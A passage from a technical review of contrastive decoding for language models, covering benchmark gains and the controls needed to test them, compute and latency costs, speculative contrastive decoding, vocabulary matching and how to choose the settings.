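|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 69.6 → 82.7 | 67.8 → 71.6 | 45.1 → 54.3 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 75.0 → 76.1 | 62.1 → 59.2 | 48.1 → 46.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 75.0 → 73.9 | 60.8 → 61.0 |

Qwen2.5-Omni gained on all three tests, including 13 points on SAKURA, while the other two models gained little or lost accuracy. The tests used no mask, and a mask could not have produced Qwen2.5-Omni's gains because it cannot change a greedy choice.

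Lin and colleagues explain this by the kinds of mistakes each model makes. Without the recording, Qwen2.5-Omni tends to begin its answer with "Hmm" or "Sorry". Subtracting those predictions discourages hesitant openings, so the model is less likely to generate text claiming that it heard nothing or is only guessing. The contrast corrected 41% of Qwen's wrong answers that claimed no audio was heard and 34% of those that were guesses or refusals, but only 23% of those with faulty reasoning and 19% of those with no stated reason.

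The first word seems to matter most. When the contrast changed the opening of an answer that denied hearing the audio, the new answer was correct 56.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% when the opening stayed the same. For answers with faulty reasoning, the two rates were almost equal. Faulty reasoning accounted for 80.5% of DeSTA2.5-Audio's errors, and unexplained wrong answers accounted for 99.5% of Audio Flamingo 3's, so there were few hesitant answers for the contrast to improve.

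The gain for Qwen is real, but it may not come from better understanding of the audio. These are multiple-choice tests, and a model that stops refusing will get some answers right by chance. A fixed penalty on "Hmm" and "Sorry", or an instruction to always choose an option, might produce part of the same gain, but Lin and colleagues did not test either.

### Text with and without the contrast

The gains that O'Brien and Lewis reported on school word problems also came mostly from comparisons with greedy decoding, so the mask can't explain them. The mask could more easily account for gains in their self-consistency experiments, which pool sampled answers, so they repeated those with the mask at α = 0.1 and the contrast switched off. As expected, the mask alone improved single sampled answers. It brought no benefit when they pooled many answers, though the full method still did. The mask adds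 little to pooled answers because a majority vote already corrects occasional errors.

In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) tested contrastive decoding on looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers many times before choosing a token. They subtracted an early pass's prediction from the final pass's prediction. As a control, they instead subtracted a prediction made from the final state plus random noise. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K word problems solved.

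| Model | Greedy decoding | Noise subtracted | Early pass subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 33.2 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 78.7 | 77.0 | 81.1 |

Arbitrary noise didn't help, which suggests that what the method subtracts matters. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because Yu and colleagues chose the best of nine settings for the Huginn contrast and the best of six for Ouro, but used only one setting for the noise. With one setting per model fixed across all benchmarks, the contrast improved GSM8K scores by 3.2 points for Huginn and 1.1 for Ouro. The Huginn gain also held across four random starting states, where the average score was 33.0% with greedy decoding and 35.9% with the contrast.

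The contrast also made some correct solutions wrong, about two for every three it corrected. In one, greedy decoding correctly wrote 43 × 3 = 129, but the contrast changed the result to 1,293. Both passes gave "2" the highest probability as the second digit, but the early pass gave it a slightly higher probability, so the subtraction ranked a comma above it. Chang and colleagues described this problem as "obvious blindness".

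### Controls for a sound test

Each of the following controls tests a different explanation for a gain.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding without contrast | The method only made sampling less random |
| Mask only, with the same α | The mask did the work |
| Ordinary sampling at a tuned temperature | The subtraction only sharpened the probabilities |
| Random noise as large as the contrast term | Any disturbance of that size would help |
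| Constant shift | The method only favours one answer or type of word |

If the contrastive method uses greedy decoding, a greedy baseline is enough to rule out the mask and the temperature as causes of the gain. Noise and a constant shift can still change the top token, so those two controls are still necessary. In open-ended text, a constant shift could be a fixed bonus or penalty for each word, such as the average contrast term for "Sorry". Yin and colleagues also recommend counting the correct answers that a method makes wrong, since the total score can rise even when there are many of them.

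Most of the text results lack some of these controls. In their experiments on open-ended writing, Li and colleagues tested the contrast without the mask, but they did not report a test of the mask without the contrast. This gap matters little for repetition in their main method, which searches for the highest-scoring text. A search with only the mask would still look for the likeliest text, which is highly repetitive, so the contrast is what prevents loops. It is less certain that the contrast explains their lead over nucleus sampling in coherence, because sampling with the mask alone, or at a lower temperature, might also have kept the text closer to its subject.

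O'Brien and Lewis included a greedy baseline and tested the mask alone, but they had no control using matched noise or a constant shift. They did find that subtracting a fully trained 7B model lowered the score, which partly makes up for this by showing that not every subtraction helps. For their pooled answers, they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with and without the contrast. At β = 0.5, an amateur that gave every token the same probability would have lowered the effective temperature to about 0.47, and they did not test ordinary sampling at that temperature.

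The most informative baseline for DoLa would be a constant shift in token scores, since a fixed penalty on declining to answer might reproduce much of its gain on TruthfulQA in the larger models. For Tang and colleagues' method, the most important baseline is a lower temperature at the same uncertain tokens.

In *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling*, contrastive text was more useful for training than ordinarily sampled text, but limiting ordinary sampling to the 200 most likely tokens closed over a third of the gap. Nucleus sampling, which also limits the candidate tokens, made the training text less useful on average when used without the contrast.

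## What does each method cost, and how are its settings chosen?

Every contrastive method needs at least one extra set of predictions for each token it adjusts. The added computation depends mainly on the size of the model that makes them.

| Method | Model runs for each generated token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 |
| MMI-antiLM | 1 chatbot, 1 general language model |
| MMI-bidi | 1, then a backward model scores each finished reply |
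| GeDi | 1 base, 2 of the small guide |
| DExperts, proxy-tuning, ThinkLogit | 1 base, 1 expert, 1 anti-expert |
| Large model minus small model | 1 expert, 1 amateur |
| Amplified tuning | 2 models of equal size |
| Classifier-free guidance, context-aware decoding, opposite prompts | 2 of the same model |
| DoLa | 1, plus the final step on some earlier layers |

Beam search multiplies these numbers by the number of partial texts it keeps.

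### Arithmetic, delay and memory

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to predict a token. By this rule, O'Brien and Lewis estimate that their 1.5B amateur adds 1.5 / 65.2, or 2.3%, to the arithmetic of the 65B expert. The total increase is 3.25% because the contrast also made solutions slightly longer. Self-consistency with 20 samples multiplies the arithmetic by about 20. Running one model with two prompts doubles the arithmetic for each generated token, although the second prompt is often shorter and so takes less arithmetic to process.

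Running times from *DExperts* show that the amount of arithmetic a method requires poorly predicts how long it takes to generate text. The base model was GPT-2 Large, and each continuation had up to 20 tokens. The middle column is calculated from the models' parameter counts.

| System | Extra arithmetic | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | – | 0.094 |
| DExperts, small experts | 32% | 0.186 |
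| DExperts, medium experts | 92% | 0.240 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 100% | 0.248 |
| GeDi | About 90% | 0.276 |
| DExperts, large experts | 200% | 0.334 |
| PPLM | – | 25.39 |

The small experts add a third to the arithmetic but double the time. A likely reason is that every model has to load its weights and run its layers in order, even when each layer involves little arithmetic.

The relative delay shrinks when the base model is larger. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for GPT-2 XL alone and 0.095 with GeDi, an increase of 58%. PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token.

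The amateur still slows decoding on newer hardware. In 2026, Liu and colleagues (not the proxy-tuning team) timed Llama models on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. An 8B expert took 6.95 milliseconds per step and a 1B amateur took 3.83, over half as long with about an eighth of the parameters. In overall speed, the expert alone was 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as contrastive decoding.

ThinkLogit's two small models add only about 9% to the parameters of its 32B base, but they slow generation from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. Zhang and colleagues blame their prototype, which runs the three models one after another. They expect little delay if the models run at the same time on separate processors, but did not test this. Each answer also takes longer because ThinkLogit makes the base model write much longer solutions.

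Separate models each need memory for their weights and for a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. One model with two prompts needs one set of weights but two caches. Memory is a small obstacle for ThinkLogit, which fits on the same two 46-gigabyte processors as its base model, but a large one for contrasting two 70B models.

### Letting the small model draft

Speculative decoding is a way to speed up a large model with a small one. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, had the small model serve as the amateur too:

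1. The amateur drafts a few tokens, usually four or five, and the system keeps its probabilities.
2. The expert computes its own probabilities at all those positions in one run.
3. The system combines the two sets into the contrastive distribution.
4. It accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, contrastive probability / amateur probability).
5. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement in proportion to max(0, contrastive probability − amateur probability).

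If every drafted token passes, the system adds one more token from the contrastive distribution. This requires one extra run of the amateur.

The output has exactly the same distribution as ordinary contrastive decoding. Suppose the amateur gives "door" a probability of 0.9 and "letter" 0.1, while contrastive decoding gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The amateur drafts "door" 90% of the time, and the system accepts that draft with probability 0.2 / 0.9, so "door" appears 20% of the time. The system accepts "letter" whenever the amateur drafts it and replaces every rejected "door" with "letter", so "letter" appears the other 80% of the time.

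In this example the system rejects 70% of drafts, because the contrast penalises exactly what the amateur likes to write. The method saves time only because the two distributions are usually much closer. Yuan and colleagues calculate the speed-up over the expert alone as:

speed-up = [(1 − a^(n+1)) / (1 − a)] / (1 + c × n + c × a^n)

Here a is the acceptance rate, n is the number of drafted tokens, and c is the time for one amateur run divided by the time for one expert run. The expression in square brackets is the average number of tokens gained per round, and the divisor is how long a round takes.

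Yuan and colleagues report a speed-up of 3.32 on GSM8K, which they calculated from an assumed c of 0.05 rather than timed. With four drafted tokens, this speed-up corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 90%. If c were 0.55, as in the timings of the 8B and 1B Llama models, the same acceptance rate would give a speed-up of only 1.15.

Liu and colleagues measured real speed-ups over ordinary contrastive decoding, not over the expert alone, and averaged them across programming, maths, general knowledge and news summaries. Each cell gives the speed-up at β = 0.1, then at β = 0.5.

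| Expert and amateur | Amateur drafts | Both models draft | Separate drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and 1B | 1.43 / 1.34 | 1.54 / 1.40 | 1.83 / 1.65 |
| Qwen3 8B and 1.7B | 1.19 / 1.05 | 1.27 / 1.08 | 1.95 / 1.71 |
| Llama 70B and 8B | 1.79 / 1.69 | 1.89 / 1.75 | 2.02 / 1.96 |

The amateur's drafts work better with a weak contrast than a strong one. For Qwen3 at β = 0.5, using them produced news summaries at 0.82 times the speed of ordinary contrastive decoding.

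The middle column shows the method from *Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). When the expert accepts a whole draft, it has already predicted one further token. That token comes from the expert's distribution alone, so the system can't automatically keep it, but can use it as a draft for the amateur to check. Fu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.11 to 2.23 times for contrastive decoding. They also proved that the method need never be slower than running both models normally, but the proof covers weighted averages of two models, not subtraction. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the method ran at 0.79 times normal speed on Qwen3's news summaries at β = 0.5.

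Liu and colleagues' own method drafts tokens with a tiny network that imitates the expert, and uses the amateur only to check them. On general-knowledge questions with the Llama 8B pair, the system accepted an average of 1.44 of this network's tokens per round, compared with 2.45 of the amateur's. The method was still faster than drafting with the amateur, because each drafted token took 0.6 milliseconds instead of about 3.5. Liu and colleagues also tried training the drafter to predict the contrastive distribution directly, but found no consistent gain. The drafter's ordinary errors were usually larger than the correction it was meant to learn.

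### Access to the scores

The methods that combine separate models need the base model's scores for every plausible token, but not its weights. The scores can be logits or log-probabilities. Commercial services have often returned scores for only a few tokens. OpenAI's interface returned 100 per step in the 2021 *DExperts* experiments and five in the later proxy-tuning test.

A short list of scores is less of a problem for the base model than for the subtracted one, because a plausibility mask usually leaves only a few candidates, all at the top of the base model's list. If the subtracted model is accessed through the service, a candidate may be missing from its list, which leaves that candidate's contrast term unknown. Scores alone are not enough for DoLa, which reads the model's earlier layers.

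Some services let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using this feature to apply contrastive decoding to closed models. A user could compute the contrast term with two local models and send it as an adjustment. But the adjustment changes at every token, so each token would need a separate request.

With open models, the subtraction is easy to implement, and O'Brien and Lewis's version takes three lines of code. Running several models in step is harder. Zhang and colleagues built ThinkLogit on the text-generation function in Hugging Face's software library. Liu and colleagues implemented ordinary contrastive decoding and all three speculative versions in SGLang, an open program for serving language models quickly. Both teams have released their code, but it is research code and will probably need adapting for newer models or software versions.

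### Combining models with different vocabularies

Subtraction requires both models to score the same tokens. If one vocabulary contains "unicorn" as a single token and the other splits it into "unic" and "orn", the models' scores for that word can't be subtracted token by token.

One solution is to match tokens by spelling. Zhang and colleagues paired tokens by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They did this once in advance, so it adds no delay. With this matching, a small Qwen pair improved large Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models on maths problems. But the closest spelling can be a different word, and the contrast then raises or lowers the wrong token.

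The other solution is to predict text byte by byte. A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one English letter, while a Chinese character typically takes three. All models can share this alphabet of 256 values, but the text so far may end in the middle of a token. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, handle this in three steps:

1. List the valid token sequences that cover the text so far, allowing the last token to run past its end.
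2. Compute each sequence's probability.
3. Add up the probabilities of all sequences that continue with the same byte.

The list stays short because only the last few tokens can vary. The conversion also makes predictions only slightly worse. On English text, OLMo2-1B scored 0.87 bits per character with the conversion and 0.85 with its normal tokens, where lower is better.

Hayase and colleagues used the method to proxy-tune Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo2-1B, which has a different vocabulary.

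| Test | Llama 8B untuned | OLMo2-1B tuned | Llama 8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The GSM8K result is more convincing because the untuned model could already solve over half the problems. On MMLU, the untuned model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the gain there may come from learning how to present an answer.

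Generating byte by byte is slower than generating token by token. An English token averages about 4.5 characters, so it takes at least four times as many steps. Matching tokens by spelling takes much less computation, but byte-level prediction avoids false matches.

### Converting the papers' settings

Papers use different letters for the same settings. O'Brien and Lewis use β for the contrast strength and α for the mask, while Liu and colleagues do the reverse. *DExperts* and ThinkLogit also use α for the contrast strength. Some papers scale the contrast differently, so the table converts their settings to the β of the softer score, (1 + β) × expert − β × subtracted.

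| Setting | Score in the paper | Conversion | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ (Fu and colleagues' μ) | expert − λ × subtracted | λ = β / (1 + β) | 1 / (1 + β) |
| Guidance weight γ | subtracted + γ × (expert − subtracted) | γ = 1 + β | 1 |
| Amateur temperature τ | expert − subtracted / τ | τ = (1 + β) / β | 1 / (1 + β) |

Dividing the softer score by 1 + β gives the λ and τ versions, and expanding the guidance formula gives the softer score itself. The final temperature in the last column doesn't affect greedy decoding. For sampling, the λ and τ versions need that temperature to produce the same probabilities as the softer score at a temperature of 1.

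| β | λ | γ | τ | Final temperature for λ and τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 |

An amateur temperature of 1 or below has no equivalent positive β, so the original settings for GPT-2 and OPT can't be converted to one. The table also applies only when the expert is the base model. *DExperts* and proxy-tuning use a separate base model, and the strength given in their papers is already β in the general formula.

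The mask should be applied before any change of temperature. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two probabilities, so a token that was a tenth as likely as the top one becomes a hundredth as likely. If the mask were applied after that change, α would have to be 0.01 to keep the same tokens that an α of 0.1 keeps at the original temperature.

### Choosing the settings

The fault to be removed should determine what to subtract.

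| Fault | What to subtract |
|---|---|
| Repetition in open-ended writing | A much smaller model from the same family |
| Replies that would suit any message | The same model without the message |
| Toxicity or the wrong tone | An anti-expert, with a matched expert added |
| Answers that ignore a document | The same model without the document |
| Lack of a skill that a small tuned model has | The small model before tuning, with the tuned one added |

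Tuning can then proceed as follows:

1. Start from α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the defaults O'Brien and Lewis used for reasoning. For a tuned-minus-untuned difference, start from β = 1, which Zhang and colleagues used for all their main tests. *DExperts* needed 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment.
2. Try several values of β, such as 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, on tasks set aside for tuning. Include easy factual questions that the base model already answers correctly, since these are where a contrast is likely to do harm.
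3. Adjust α if necessary. O'Brien and Lewis found that it made little difference while β was below 1. Yuan and colleagues got their best results with 0.1 on Wikipedia text but 0.5 on maths, programming and instructions.
4. Fix the settings and measure the result on new tasks, with the controls for the mask, temperature and constant shifts.

Three signs suggest that the contrast is too strong. Odd, rare words mean that implausible tokens are getting through, and a higher α or a lower β can help. The model may also stop giving obvious answers that it gave before, in which case a lower β can help. Finally, if perplexity climbs steadily with β, that is a reason to read samples of the text.
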